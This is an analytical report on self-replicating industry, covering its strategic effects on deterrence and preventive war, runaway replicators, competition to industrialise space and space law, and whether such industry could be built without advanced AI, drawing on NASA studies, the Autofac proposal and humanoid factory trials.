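Christian Brose, the president of the American arms maker Anduril, argues in a Hoover Institution interview that the United States is unprepared for a long war because it has thin stockpiles and relies on expensive weapons that are hard to replace. His company sells cheaper automated weapons, so he has an interest in this conclusion. If he is right, the ability to expand production during a war could matter more than the size of the arsenal at the start.

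### Nuclear weapons

According to a Forethought podcast summary, twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The Cold War is a counterexample. The American economy was at least about twice the size of the Soviet one throughout, but the United States never had a 30-year lead in weapons overall, and it could not have attacked the Soviet Union without risking its own destruction.

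Even a longer lead might not be enough to stop a nuclear attack. Kokotajlo, who thinks a six-month lead in AI could be worth 50 years of normal progress, suggests imagining Israel's armed forces fighting the American forces of 50 years earlier. Today's Israeli aircraft would probably do very well against American aircraft of 1976. But the United States had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads that year, and Israel could not count on stopping them all.

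Replicating industry might weaken nuclear deterrence by making missile defences cheap. Suppose a rival launches 1,000 warheads and each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target. With three interceptors per warhead, one warhead gets through on average. With five, there is about a 1% chance that any get through. That defence would take 5,000 interceptors, a small order for an industry that had doubled several times.

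This calculation assumes that interceptors fail independently, which is unlikely. A decoy that fools the first interceptor will probably fool the other four. The rival could also hide warheads on submarines or deliver them by other means. More output would help with some of these problems, but the defender would also need much better sensors and would have to trust a system that nobody could fully test.

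### Attacks on factories and power plants

An enemy could stop an industry from growing by destroying less than half of it. If every product needed a part made in plants that were 2% of all capital, destroying half of those plants, or 1% of all capital, could halve output. Chip factories, large transformers and metal refineries are plausible targets. Solar panels would be harder to destroy because they cover so much land, though the lines that carry their power would still be exposed.

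The bombing of Germany in the Second World War fits this pattern. German arms production kept rising until the summer of 1944 despite heavy bombing, but attacks on synthetic fuel plants that year left aircraft and tanks short of fuel.

A fast-growing industry could easily produce enough to repair damage. An economy that doubles every year makes about 1% of its own capital in five days, or in less than two weeks at half speed. Delay would be a harder problem, because a new plant might take six months or a year to build. Spare plants in different places would reduce the risk but slow growth a little. Defenders could also use fast production to multiply their air defences, so it would help them as much as it would help an attacker who had it.

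### The incentive to attack early

Davidson's note for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the rest leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it. They might have a strong reason to. Political scientists have long argued that a country may start a war because its rival is growing stronger and cannot credibly promise not to use that strength later.

Bonfatti and O'Rourke assume that each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two sides' total military strength. Two equally strong countries would then each have a 50% chance. If one doubled its strength every year for two years while the other's strength stayed the same, the weaker country's chance would fall to 20%.

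Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of whatever the two countries are fighting over. If the slower country attacks now, it can expect 50% × 80%, or 40% of the original total. If the slower country waits two years, the faster one can expect 80% × 80%, or 64%, from a war, so it has no reason to accept less in a peaceful deal. That leaves the slower country at most 36%, less than the 40% it can expect from attacking now. If the faster country had grown by only 3% a year, a peaceful deal could still leave the slower one up to 59%.

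Nuclear weapons greatly weaken this incentive. If a war would destroy 90% of what was at stake, attacking now would be worth only 5%, and almost any later deal would be better. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building a bomb. So the incentive to attack early doesn't make war inevitable, even when one side has a large temporary advantage.

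Bonfatti and O'Rourke focus on why a weaker country that is catching up might attack first. In their model, industry grows at least as fast as the domestic supply of raw materials, and when it grows faster, the country imports a rising share of the materials it needs. If the stronger power could blockade it, the growing country may fight before it becomes even more dependent on imports. They apply the model to Germany before the First World War, to Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 and to Japan's attack on the West later that year. They do not claim that the model fully explains any of these wars.

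By analogy, a country whose replicating factories relied on foreign chips or magnets might try to seize the suppliers before anyone could cut it off. A country that could make nearly everything itself would have less reason to do this, and an embargo would work only while its industry was still young. In the online discussion of Forethought's post, Kokotajlo thought that even a very strict blockade might fail, depending on how much manufacturing and raw material a country needs to start a robot economy.

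### Runaway replicators

Freeman Dyson raised concerns about self-reproducing machines in a 1972 lecture, according to Freitas and Merkle. The best-known warning comes from *Engines of Creation*, in which Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and destroy the living world within days. He wrote that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents" with such machines. This scenario became known as the "grey goo" problem.

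*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was a first attempt to calculate how quickly self-replicating machines could consume all living matter. Freitas thought such machines would be very hard to design and were highly unlikely to arise by accident. He also found that waste heat would slow them down. If building each kilogram of machinery released about 100 megajoules of heat, the machines would need about 20 months to consume all living matter while warming the Earth by only 4°C. They would then be releasing roughly 10,000 terawatts of heat, more than 500 times humanity's present energy use.

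Faster machines would produce more heat and so be easier to detect. In one of Freitas's examples, heat starts to limit growth when the machines have consumed only 0.001% of living matter. They still have about 17 doublings to go, and each takes twice as long as the one before. Consuming the rest takes about seven more months, which might give people time to respond.

These calculations describe machines that don't exist, and they depend heavily on the energy figure. If building a kilogram released a thousandth as much heat, the machines could work a thousand times faster at the same temperature. Freitas knew of no design that efficient. He also assumed the heat would stay near the surface, although the oceans could in principle absorb it while warming very little.

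Detecting the machines would not be enough to stop them. Freitas and Merkle think effective countermeasures should be possible, but would take a lot of work to develop and deploy. They oppose a ban on research into atomically precise manufacturing because they expect it would fail and mainly hold back the responsible groups working on defences. This argument is weaker against a narrower ban on machines that can operate and replicate in the wild.

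Chris Phoenix and Drexler supported such a ban in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004). They argued that very productive factories don't need free-living replicators. A factory can make the parts for another factory while its machines stay fixed in place, depend on supplied materials and have no ability to evolve. Building a dangerous replicator would therefore take deliberate effort and bring little benefit. They thought other weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment, so they worried more about an arms race.

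## Would the first to industrialise space control it?

The first country or company to industrialise space could end up with most of the Solar System. It would probably need a lead of several years, or machines that doubled very quickly, and it would have to survive while it was still small. On Earth, a follower can catch up because each country reaches its own limit to growth. In space, everyone would draw on the same unclaimed sunlight and rock, so a follower couldn't use what the leader had already taken.

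### Earth, Sun or galaxy

One researcher in space governance divides the competition into three stages. First, someone might take control of the Earth's resources, either with the most powerful superintelligence or by mastering self-replicating machines. If nobody did, someone might take control of the Solar System by building a Dyson swarm. If that failed too, someone might try to reach most of the galaxy's stars before anyone else. The researcher guesses that events on Earth will determine about 70% of the long-term future, events around the Sun about 30%, and the race for the galaxy almost none.

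The galaxy gets so little weight because the race to other stars depends on who controls the Sun. In about 2040, one rival might send a replicator straight to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, while another builds solar collectors at home. A rocket trip would probably take the first rival's craft around a century. The first rival could also push its craft with lasers, but the second might block the beam on the way out or when the craft needed it to slow down. The second could later use its collectors to launch faster probes to thousands of stars.

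In the first stage of the argument, replicators play the same role as superintelligence, and the researcher thinks they might be developed without it. But replicators alone wouldn't be enough to win the contest on Earth if rivals had them too.

The second stage matters because the Sun's output is so large. The researcher says that 0.1% of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times as much energy as the Earth, but this is too low if it refers to human energy use. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and people use about 1.8 × 10¹³, so 0.1% of the Sun's output is roughly 20 billion times human use. It is also about three million times the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, so no industry confined to the Earth could match it.

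### What share would the leader get?

In the Forethought post on outgrowing the world, Davidson asks, but doesn't try to settle, whether a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the resources in space or more than 90%. Other countries would have a strong reason to insist on their share, because otherwise they could expect the leader to dominate them. The leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty.

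If a country with 60% of world output gets only 60% of space, expansion doesn't make anyone dominant, but it could still make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because it has better technology. Once it reaches the limits of technology, the others will catch up. But if it has already taken 90% of the Solar System, it can keep that share even after they do.

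With a head start, a leader with 60% of the world's industry could end up with 90% of the holdings in space. Suppose every country puts machines into space in proportion to its industry, all the machines double at the same rate, and everyone keeps what they reach first. If everyone started together, the ratio of the leader's holdings to everyone else's would be 60:40, or 1.5. Raising it to 90:10, or 9, is a sixfold increase, which takes 2.6 doublings. At the eight-and-a-half-month doubling time implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury, the leader would have to start 22 months before the others.

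| Share of world industry | Lead needed for 90% of space, doubling every 8.5 months | Lead needed for 99%, doubling every 8.5 months | Lead needed for 90%, doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.8 years | 4.3 years | 2.6 months |
| 25% | 3.4 years | 5.8 years | 4.8 months |
| 1% | 6.9 years | 9.4 years | 9.8 months |

There could be a winner-takes-all effect, but its size depends on the doubling time. A small country would need a lead of nearly seven years at the slower doubling time and less than ten months at the faster one.

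The effect disappears if growth stops being exponential. Suppose waste heat limits two equal rivals to adding a fixed amount of equipment each year, and they take a century to use up the available material. A two-year head start would give the leader only about 50.5% of the material.

### How a leader might stay ahead

The researcher describes several ways for a leader around the Sun to keep its advantage. One depends on most of the growth coming late. A swarm that captures 0.1% of the Sun's output is only ten doublings from completion. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, those doublings take about seven years out of some 35, so the swarm would reach 0.1% about 80% of the way through the schedule. In the researcher's example, the first mover has about five times as much energy as the second after 36 years, which corresponds to a head start of about 20 months at the same doubling time. The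 ratio would have been roughly the same many years earlier, but both arrays would have been too small for the gap to threaten anyone.

A leader might also disguise the project as asteroid mining. It could say that the collectors only powered the mine, turn their thin edges towards the Earth, or work on the far side of the Sun. The researcher gives this about a 20% chance of working, and then only briefly. Even 20% may be too high, because a collector has to face the Sun and so can be edge-on to the Earth only at certain points in its orbit, and a space telescope elsewhere in the Solar System could see behind the Sun.

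Rivals that noticed late would have to spend much more to catch up. The researcher estimates that the leader's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years and 150 times after five. If the leader had started with $500 million, a rival that began four years later would need $40 billion to match it, and might not be able to build and launch that much equipment in time.

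But $40 billion is only about 0.04% of a year's world output. A large country could afford it, especially if its own economy had been doubling every year in the meantime. The cost becomes prohibitive only with a longer delay or faster machines. If the leader's collectors doubled every eight and a half months, matching them after ten years would cost about $9 trillion. If they doubled every month, it would cost $2 trillion after one year.

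Finally, collectors near the Sun could shade those farther out. They would also need less material, because a collector at half the distance catches the same light with a quarter of the area. The researcher expects rivals to build closer and closer to the Sun until their equipment overheats, which would favour whoever had the best design. A flat collector that absorbed all the light and radiated heat from both sides would reach about 60°C at the Earth's distance and 775°C at a tenth of that distance, far too hot for ordinary solar cells.

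A swarm of solar collectors wouldn't shade others much until a large part of it had been built, because collectors that capture 0.1% of the Sun's light leave 99.9% for everyone else. O'Brien, in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?*, gives solar energy in space as an example of a resource that anyone can use without leaving less for others. That is true for today's satellites but wouldn't be if one owner captured half the Sun's output.

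### Could anyone get a long enough lead?

Industrial growth on Earth might decide who controls space before growth in space does. A square kilometre of collectors near Mercury would deliver about three billion watts, a six-thousandth of the power people now use. If the collectors doubled every eight and a half months, they would match today's energy use in about nine years, and the most that Binder's thin panels could supply on Earth in about 15. Anyone who became dominant on Earth during that time could stop the project or take it over.

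The researcher replies that a country that was losing on Earth could switch to space and overtake the leader there. This could work if the leader ignored space or was too busy competing on Earth to spare resources for it. It would be less likely to work if the leader were watching and had more rockets.

Rivals with similar technology would probably start at about the same time. Anyone who could build self-replicating factories on asteroids could presumably build them on Earth too. Rivals would have little reason to wait, because they would know that a year's delay could be decisive. According to New Space Economy's *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, a 2023 RAND report argued that in military space planning, the advantage of investing first can be temporary because adversaries adapt.

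A long lead seems more likely to come from unequal access to space than from a secret invention. In one of the researcher's scenarios, AI speeds up robotics from 2030, and one or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining. One of them then starts making solar collectors, with a lead of about five years because nobody else has the equipment in space or the claims to asteroids. Governments could see such a company growing for years, so they would have time to regulate it or pay for a competitor.

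The technology is also a long way off. The researcher thinks construction of a swarm could start between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years, but calls the estimate of construction time a subjective opinion. A critic of the scenario doubted that anyone could develop the technology both quickly and secretly, because it would take a research programme larger than Apollo.

Distance would make control harder even for a clear winner. A radio signal takes about 15 to 30 minutes to travel from Earth to Ceres, so machines or colonists there would have to make most decisions themselves. A government that industrialised the asteroid belt first could still lose control of its industry there.

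### Blocking other countries' launches

A leader could try to keep everyone else on Earth. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Fin Moorhouse examined whether debris in low orbit could do this. He used a simple model:

expected collisions per launch = *n* × *σ* × *v* × *T*.

Here *n* is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre and *σ* is the rocket's cross-sectional area, about 100 square metres. The fragments move at a speed *v* of about ten kilometres a second relative to the rocket, which spends a time *T* of about 500 seconds among them. The rocket gets through with probability *e*^(−*C*), where *C* is the expected number of collisions.

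| Debris in low orbit | Expected collisions per launch | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|
| Present level | 0.0000005 | Almost certain |
| After an accidental chain of collisions, on very pessimistic assumptions | 0.25 | 78% |
| About 59,000 tonnes of deliberately released grains | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| About 590,000 tonnes of deliberately released grains | 100 | Practically zero |

(The note gives 6,000 and 60,000 tons for the last two rows, but its own formula requires ten times as much. The error comes from converting kilograms to tons.)

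An accidental chain of collisions, known as Kessler syndrome, could ruin low orbits for satellites, which spend years among the fragments. It would hardly stop anyone from leaving the Earth, because a departing rocket passes through the debris in minutes.

Debris released deliberately would be more dangerous. The last two rows assume millimetre-wide grains, each of which would destroy any rocket it hit. Rockets carried only about 2,000 tons into orbit in 2024, so launching even 59,000 tonnes would be a huge undertaking. It would cost $59 billion at $1,000 a kilogram. Moorhouse expects launch prices to fall to about 2% of their present level in 15 years, which would reduce the cost to about $1.2 billion.

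Shields would undo much of this. A thin outer sheet breaks a fast-moving fragment into a cloud of smaller pieces, which spread out before they hit the wall behind. For a two-gram fragment, Moorhouse calculates that an aluminium wall 0.66 centimetres thick would be enough, and rocket tanks are already about half a centimetre thick. If shields stopped 99% of the dangerous grains, a rocket facing 100 collisions would have a 37% chance of getting through, rising to 90% if they stopped 99.9%. But grains made of a material that didn't shatter might require a wall 4.6 centimetres thick. For a rocket the size of a Falcon 9, which weighs about 30 tonnes without fuel, that would mean about 75 tonnes of shielding.

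The leader would also need a self-sufficient base beyond the Earth before it created the debris, because the debris would block its own launches. It would then have to launch thousands of tonnes of grains while other countries tried to bomb its launch sites or sent up their own spacecraft, and if it could defeat all of them, it wouldn't need the debris.

A base on the Moon would be safer from attack, and lifting material from there takes much less energy. But a rock thrown from the Moon towards the Earth won't settle into a low orbit unless something slows it down. Braking in the upper atmosphere would take three to six months and require careful steering, so the base would need to launch guided vehicles instead of loose rock. Very fine grains also fall out of orbit within days or months, so someone would have to keep replacing them.

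Moorhouse concludes that debris probably wouldn't stop shielded rockets from leaving Earth. In *Could space debris block access to outer space*, a discussion of the work, he says that before he looked into debris he thought it might be very important, and that there may be much better ways to block launches. His note doesn't examine the alternatives, such as sabotaging launch sites or shooting rockets down as they climb.

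Some weapons for attacking spacecraft already exist. The United States, China, Russia and India have shown that they can destroy satellites, according to Space Insider. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* adds that a country with missile defences has a latent ability to hit satellites. A missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres can typically lift the same payload to a height of about 1,000 kilometres. But using such weapons to stop every launch by a major power would mean open war, so blocking launches looks more like a way to use military dominance than to gain it.

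### Attack and defence in space

A small industry in space would be easy to attack. It might consist of one base at a known location, which a single hit could destroy. For the first decade or so, its rivals on Earth would have far more energy and more factories. They might have a strong reason to attack while they were still stronger, just as a country may attack a fast-growing neighbour.

A large swarm would be much harder to destroy, because each collector could work without the others. An industry that doubled every eight and a half months could lose more than 60% of its equipment every year without shrinking. The swarm could also do enormous damage. If it captured 0.1% of the Sun's output, a millionth of that power, aimed at the Earth, would deliver about three times the energy that the planet absorbs from sunlight.

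Distance helps targets that can move. If an attacker is as far from its target as the Earth is from the Sun, it sees the target as it was eight minutes ago, and a laser beam takes another eight minutes to arrive. In those sixteen minutes, a spacecraft accelerating at a thousandth of the Earth's gravity would move about five kilometres from its expected position. A mine or a city couldn't move out of the way, so the swarm's owner would have a large advantage over rivals on Earth, but a smaller one over rivals whose equipment was spread across many orbits.

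The researcher guesses that in a war between stars, a defender would need only a fifth, or perhaps a twentieth, of the attacker's resources. A cloud of debris around the defender's star could give warning of an attack and absorb the first shots. The defender could make repairs with nearby energy and material, while the attacker would have to send everything across light years and wait decades or centuries to see whether the attack had worked. Much of this advantage disappears inside the Solar System, where an attacker could see the results within hours and fire again.

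Greater industrial capacity might also be less of an advantage in space than on Earth. CGSR (2025), a workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research, argues that the United States should stop planning for a war of attrition in space, which favours the side with more equipment, and rely instead on agility, deception and speed. This would require spacecraft that can manoeuvre and refuel. But the advice concerns today's small fleets. A side with a thousand times as many spacecraft could lose most of them to a more agile opponent and still have the larger fleet.

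### What the law allows

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to appropriate the Moon, planets and other bodies by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". According to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, people disagree about whether this applies only to states or also to private owners, and about whether someone can own material after removing it from the ground. Common Wealth opposes private ownership, and says the usual interpretation until recently was that the treaty banned all appropriation.

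In 2015 the US Congress recognised a private right to own and sell resources from space, as Arena Magazine's *An American Moon Economy* explains. The Guardian (2025) reported that Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan also license the use of space resources, while Russia and China defend space as common property. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review counted fifty signatories to the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for the peaceful use of lunar resources. Russia and China had not signed.

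The difference between owning the ground and owning what is extracted from it would matter much less for a replicating industry that could turn a whole asteroid into machinery than it does for a small mine. The industry's owner would never have to claim the asteroid, because all of it would eventually become extracted material.

No rule appears to limit how much sunlight anyone may collect. Spacecraft already run on solar power without other countries' permission. Japan and the United States have brought back asteroid samples and treated them as their own, with little objection. The researcher concludes that building a swarm to seize power would currently be legal.

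Some existing rules also reward whoever arrives first. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations body, grants radio frequencies in the high orbit used by many communications satellites first come, first served, according to Phenomenal World (2026). A similar rule for asteroids or for orbits close to the Sun would make a head start much more valuable. Agreeing in advance how to divide them would make it less valuable, but such an agreement may be getting harder to reach. *Is space a Global Common?* (Martinez and Johnson, 2026) argues that fewer countries now accept that space is a global commons.

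Governments may gain from the lack of clear rules. Francois and Polanco (2026), in *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce*, compare future space companies to the first multinationals and expect that some may use force to take resources from others. International law makes governments, not companies, liable for the damage, yet governments subsidise research that makes their companies better at such conflicts. Francois and Polanco explain the subsidies as a bargaining tactic, because a government whose companies are more dangerous can demand better terms in a treaty that outlaws the fighting.

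## Could self-replicating industry be built without advanced AI?

People could probably build a self-replicating industry without advanced AI if they accepted slow growth or did part of the work themselves. An industry that doubled every year without human help would be much harder to build, because its machines would have to handle thousands of kinds of faults. No factory robot in 2026 is known to come close to doing this. "Advanced AI" here means AI at or above human level, which excludes ordinary control software and robots that have learned a few narrow skills.

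### What the intelligence is for

Designing a replicating system, running it, fixing its faults and adapting it to new sites all require intelligence or some substitute for it.

Design may take the most thought, but engineers can finish it before the first machine starts. According to *Realization*, the part of the 1982 NASA report that plans how to develop a replicator, such systems would probably be the most complex self-running machines anyone has devised. Every copy uses the same design, though, so the design work doesn't grow with the number of copies.

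Running the system can take almost no intelligence. NASA describes von Neumann's machine as following its instructions "without really understanding what it is doing". A 3D printer works in much the same way.

Bacteria show that fixing faults needn't take intelligence either. Without error correction, the enzyme that copies the DNA of *E. coli* would make dozens of mistakes per copy. It corrects most of them itself, other enzymes repair most of the rest, and fewer than one copy in a hundred ends up with an error. Bacteria also spread to new places without planning, because only a few of them need to survive.

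Bacteria prove that a replicator can run without intelligence, but they are weak evidence that engineers could soon design one. Evolution probably took hundreds of millions of years to produce them. They also have an advantage over factories, because all molecules of a given sugar are alike, while ores, castings and factory floors vary.

Unfamiliar sites make the other tasks harder. *Automation And Robotics*, a paper from a conference on lunar bases, argues that automated systems need more intelligence when they face more uncertainty. Engineers can reduce the uncertainty by preparing the site first, but then someone has to do this for every new factory.

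### What the NASA and Autofac plans assume

Freitas and Zachary expected the lunar factory's central computer to schedule production, order inspections and repairs, and respond immediately to emergencies. A spacecraft would map the landing site from orbit to a resolution of one metre, and the robots and the computer would choose the exact spot after landing. They roughly estimated that the computers would need 16 billion bits (about 2 gigabytes) to operate the factory and 272 billion bits (about 34 gigabytes) to describe it. An ordinary phone can now hold that much, so memory is no longer an obstacle, but the software is still missing.

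The NASA team didn't think existing AI was good enough. According to NASA's abstract, the study assessed technologies that engineers would still have to develop to make such missions feasible by the end of the century. *Realization* lists research that NASA should fund, including machine intelligence, computer vision, and "consciousness, goal-directed behavior, and free will in large-scale systems".

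Its proposed timeline runs for 20 years. The team thought the first stage, in which a robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts, would take about five years and cost $5 million to $50 million in 1980 dollars. They found no fundamental obstacle, but said this stage would require better robot programming and robots redesigned for easy assembly.

Another chapter, *Technology Assessment of Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, gives a timetable for a related project, a probe that would map Saturn's moon Titan and select sites to investigate without human direction. The team expected a launch in about 1995, but no such probe had left Earth by 2026. The NASA plan is evidence that replication needs no new physics, but it relied on AI that took longer to develop than the team expected.

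Feynman believes that the necessary AI already exists. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, he wrote that such a machine "has finally become feasible". His Autofac would use a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. In 2024, such models could do short manual jobs such as folding laundry, but they were bad at arithmetic, long plans and precise movement. Feynman would leave these to a calculator, project-planning software and the programs that machine shops use to turn a drawing into tool movements. The model would choose the next task from a list, clamp parts in place and detect when something went wrong.

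The model would learn from metalworking books and videos of machinists at work. People could also steer an Autofac through each job while explaining their actions, which would give the best training data but cost the most. When the model got stuck, it would send a person a request for help.

One reader thought Feynman vastly overestimated how well language models could break a job into steps and detect when it was complete. The models have since become better at long computer tasks, but that is only indirect evidence that they could do physical work such as clearing a jammed lathe.

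| Task | Bacterium | NASA's lunar factory | Autofac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Evolution | Engineers, with help from computers | Engineers |
| Running | Chemistry | Central computer and robots | Vision-language model and machine-shop software |
| Fixing faults | Repair enzymes, and many cells die | Repair robots under the computer's control | The model, then a person |
| New sites | Chance | Map from orbit, then robots choose the spot | People choose the first site |

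### How small errors add up

Suppose that copying a machine takes 10,000 steps, each of which succeeds 99.99% of the time. If a single error ruins the copy, the chance of success is

0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

A 37% success rate wouldn't necessarily stop replication. Suppose each machine attempts seven copies before it wears out, the minimum Feynman expects an Autofac to complete. It would then produce 2.6 working copies on average. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the number of machines grows by 37% per round, so it doubles every 2.2 rounds instead of every round.

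But the margin is small. If each step succeeds 99.98% of the time, only 13.5% of copies work, and seven attempts produce 0.95 working copies on average. Each generation is then smaller than the last, and the machines die out.

Discarding failed copies makes sense only if they are small and cheap. Scrapping a steelworks over one bad weld would be wasteful, so a large system has to find and correct its errors. If the 99.99% machine corrected 99% of its errors, 99% of its copies would work. A machine that succeeded in only 98% of its operations would average 200 errors per copy, and would have to correct more than 99.6% of them to have an even chance of producing a working copy.

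Engineers can plan for many errors. A sensor can detect a broken drill, and a robot can replace it, or pick up a dropped part and try again. The errors that require intelligence are mostly those nobody foresaw or those that look a little different each time.

### Fixed automation

Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements in workspaces engineers have arranged for them. According to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, five million industrial robots were operating in 2025, and companies installed more than 600,000 that year (Market Business News, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

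The NASA team predicted that using robots to make robots would lower their price, which would increase demand and lead to more automation. Robots have helped to make other robots since 1981, but the total number of robots grew by only 9% in 2025. At that rate, it doubles every eight years. Both demand and technology limit this growth, so the figure doesn't show how fast robots could multiply.

Some plants run "lights-out", with nobody on the production floor, usually for a shift or a few days at a time. Freitas and Merkle described several in 2004. At one machine-tool company in Leicester, an operator set up two machines at 6 p.m., checked them at 9 p.m. and left them to run until 7 a.m. Haas Automation, a Californian maker of computer-controlled machine tools, ran its machine shop for a second shift with almost nobody there. But it assembled these tools during only one shift, presumably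 because assembly still needed people.

One reader of Feynman's proposal had worked at a company that tried for more than a decade to fully automate its production. Its robotic cells often ran for more than six hours without help, though some needed frequent attention. The reader said machinists were still needed for jobs such as changing worn cutting tips and removing tangles of metal shavings.

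Engineers have to tailor each automated line to its product, but this would matter less for a replicator that made only a few products, because every copy could use the same line designs.

A replicator with only fixed automation therefore seems possible in principle, if it had uniform materials and a controlled environment. Nobody has designed one that covers every step from ore to finished machines. With existing methods, people would still have to build each new site and deal with unexpected faults.

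### People on site

A self-replicating industry with workers on site needs no new AI. Its growth depends on how much each worker can produce, which partial automation can raise a lot.

In the 1970s, Ingersoll-Rand had six computer-controlled machine tools that could make about 500 different parts. Freitas and Zachary report that three operators and a supervisor ran them, and that the same output would otherwise have taken 30 machines and 30 operators. If all industry needed four workers where it now needs 30, a fixed workforce could produce 7.5 times as much, or almost three doublings. A Japanese government study from the same decade proposed a plant in which ten people would do the work of about 750. The same calculation gives a 75-fold increase, or just over six doublings.

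The second figure was a goal, and both cover only part of the economy. Making parts is also easier to automate than construction or repair. But the figures show that industry could grow a great deal before it needed machines that could operate without human help.

Freitas and Merkle describe another system that might replicate with human operators. The company Science Network designed a $3.2 million assembly plant that would make more than 700 kinds of small factory, each in a shipping container. Some of these factories would make machine tools, ball bearings, electrical generators or steel nails. Freitas and Merkle think the plant could plausibly make everything needed for a second one, though they found no confirmation of this.

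Keeping people on site costs much more in space than on Earth. If each lunar factory needed a resident crew of ten, a thousand factories would need 10,000 people, all supplied with air, food and protection from radiation. The factories could still replicate, but only as fast as the settlement could grow to staff them.

### Teleoperation

Teleoperation avoids the cost of housing workers in space and supplies the intelligence that robots lack. One reader of Feynman's proposal thought that engineers could have built a teleoperated Autofac decades ago, with imported electronics, but that it couldn't compete with ordinary factories.

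Teleoperation alone doesn't reduce the amount of human work. A robot that needs an operator's full attention does at most one person's work, and less if the operator works more slowly through the robot than by hand. Teleoperation helps mainly where people can't go or are expensive to bring in.

Distance makes remote operation slower. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. If an operator made 100 small corrections while fitting a part, and waited to see the result of each, the delay would add more than four minutes. On Ceres, where the round trip takes 30 to 60 minutes, the same job would take two to four days.

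Korf (1982), in *Space Robotics*, concluded that teleoperation would be unsatisfactory for space work because of these delays, limited bandwidth, and the cost and limited performance of human operators, and proposed autonomous robots instead. Bandwidth would seriously constrain a large industry. A million robots, each sending five megabits of video a second, would need a link with a capacity of five terabits a second.

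Freitas and Zachary suggested a compromise in which the factory's computer handles routine work and people on Earth supervise. An operator could send an instruction such as "fit this bolt", and the robot would make the small corrections itself. On the Moon, this would reduce the delay to a few seconds per instruction, so teleoperation looks like a reasonable way to start a lunar industry. But in the asteroid belt, robots would have to finish whole jobs and deal with most faults on their own.

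### How many robots can one person supervise?

If one person can supervise ten robots, a billion robots need 100 million supervisors. If the robots work around the clock, covering every shift takes more than 400 million supervisors, over a tenth of the world's workers. A company could easily find supervisors for its first 100,000 robots, so human supervision would allow many early doublings before it held back growth.

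After that, the number of robots could grow only as fast as

growth in supervisors × growth in robots per supervisor.

For example, if the number of supervisors rose by 3% a year and each could look after 20% more robots every year, the number of robots would rise by about 24% a year and double in a little over three years. For the number of robots to double every year with the same growth in supervisors, each supervisor would have to look after almost twice as many robots as the year before.

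Feynman recognised that human help per Autofac would have to fall exponentially as their numbers grew. He proposed sending each answer to every Autofac, so that people wouldn't have to solve the same problem twice. The amount of help would then depend on how many new kinds of problem came up, not on the number of machines. But he wasn't sure how to update the AI model while it was running. Shared answers would also help only if an Autofac could carry them out. If an Autofac jammed somewhere its own robot couldn't reach, a person or another robot would have to go there.

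### Robots with learned skills

Robots that learn from examples can handle more variation than robots that repeat programmed movements. Since 2025, several companies have tested humanoid robots of this kind in factories. Most published results come from the companies themselves.

The most detailed figures are from ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* says that about a dozen humanoids load and move parts at the company. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. In a year, the robots handled more than 60,000 parts with a success rate above 98%. They ran for only about 1,000 hours. This is probably the total for all the robots, since loading 60,000 parts at that speed would take about 600 hours. If so, each robot worked for about 80 hours in the year, or two 40-hour weeks.

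*F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, a post by the robot's maker, Figure, describes an 11-month trial in South Carolina. The robots worked ten-hour shifts and loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. According to Assembly Magazine (2025), two humanoids placed sheet metal on a fixture, and a conventional robot then welded it. The humanoids had targets for speed, accuracy and how often people had to intervene.

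Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) covers several other trials. The table compares the results.

| Robot and task | Time per task | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|
| ZhaoFeng: loading bearing parts | 35–40 seconds (skilled worker: 15) | Under 2% |
| BMW: loading sheet metal | About 50 seconds on average | – |
| Aitu robots: separating pieces of one kind of fabric | – | 3% |
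| G2 robot: electronics factory | About 12.6 seconds on average | None in 2,283 tasks |
| G2 robot: cutting screw threads in seat-belt parts | 12.9 seconds at best (worker: 18) | – |

Robots can therefore beat people at some individual tasks. But the error-free trial was too short to establish the 99.99% reliability in the earlier example. A robot with an error rate of 0.13% would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 2,283 tasks without a mistake. To establish an error rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence, a robot would have to complete about 30,000 tasks without a mistake, or about 13 such shifts.

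The ZhaoFeng figures also give a rough estimate of how many robots one person could supervise. At a success rate of 98%, a robot fails about once every half hour. If each failure took a person five minutes to fix, one person could look after about six robots. For a million supervisors on duty to look after a billion robots, each robot could need help at most once every 83 hours. With robots working at the same speed, that would require a success rate of about 99.99%.

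### What people still do

The trials mostly involve loading, sorting and moving parts. City News Service says that humanoids are unlikely to take over wiring, welding, painting or polishing in car production for at least eight years. Conventional robots already weld and paint cars, but the gap in wiring matters because almost every machine in a replicating industry would need it. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, told Xinhua that humanoids can do individual processes well but cannot run a whole production flow without people.

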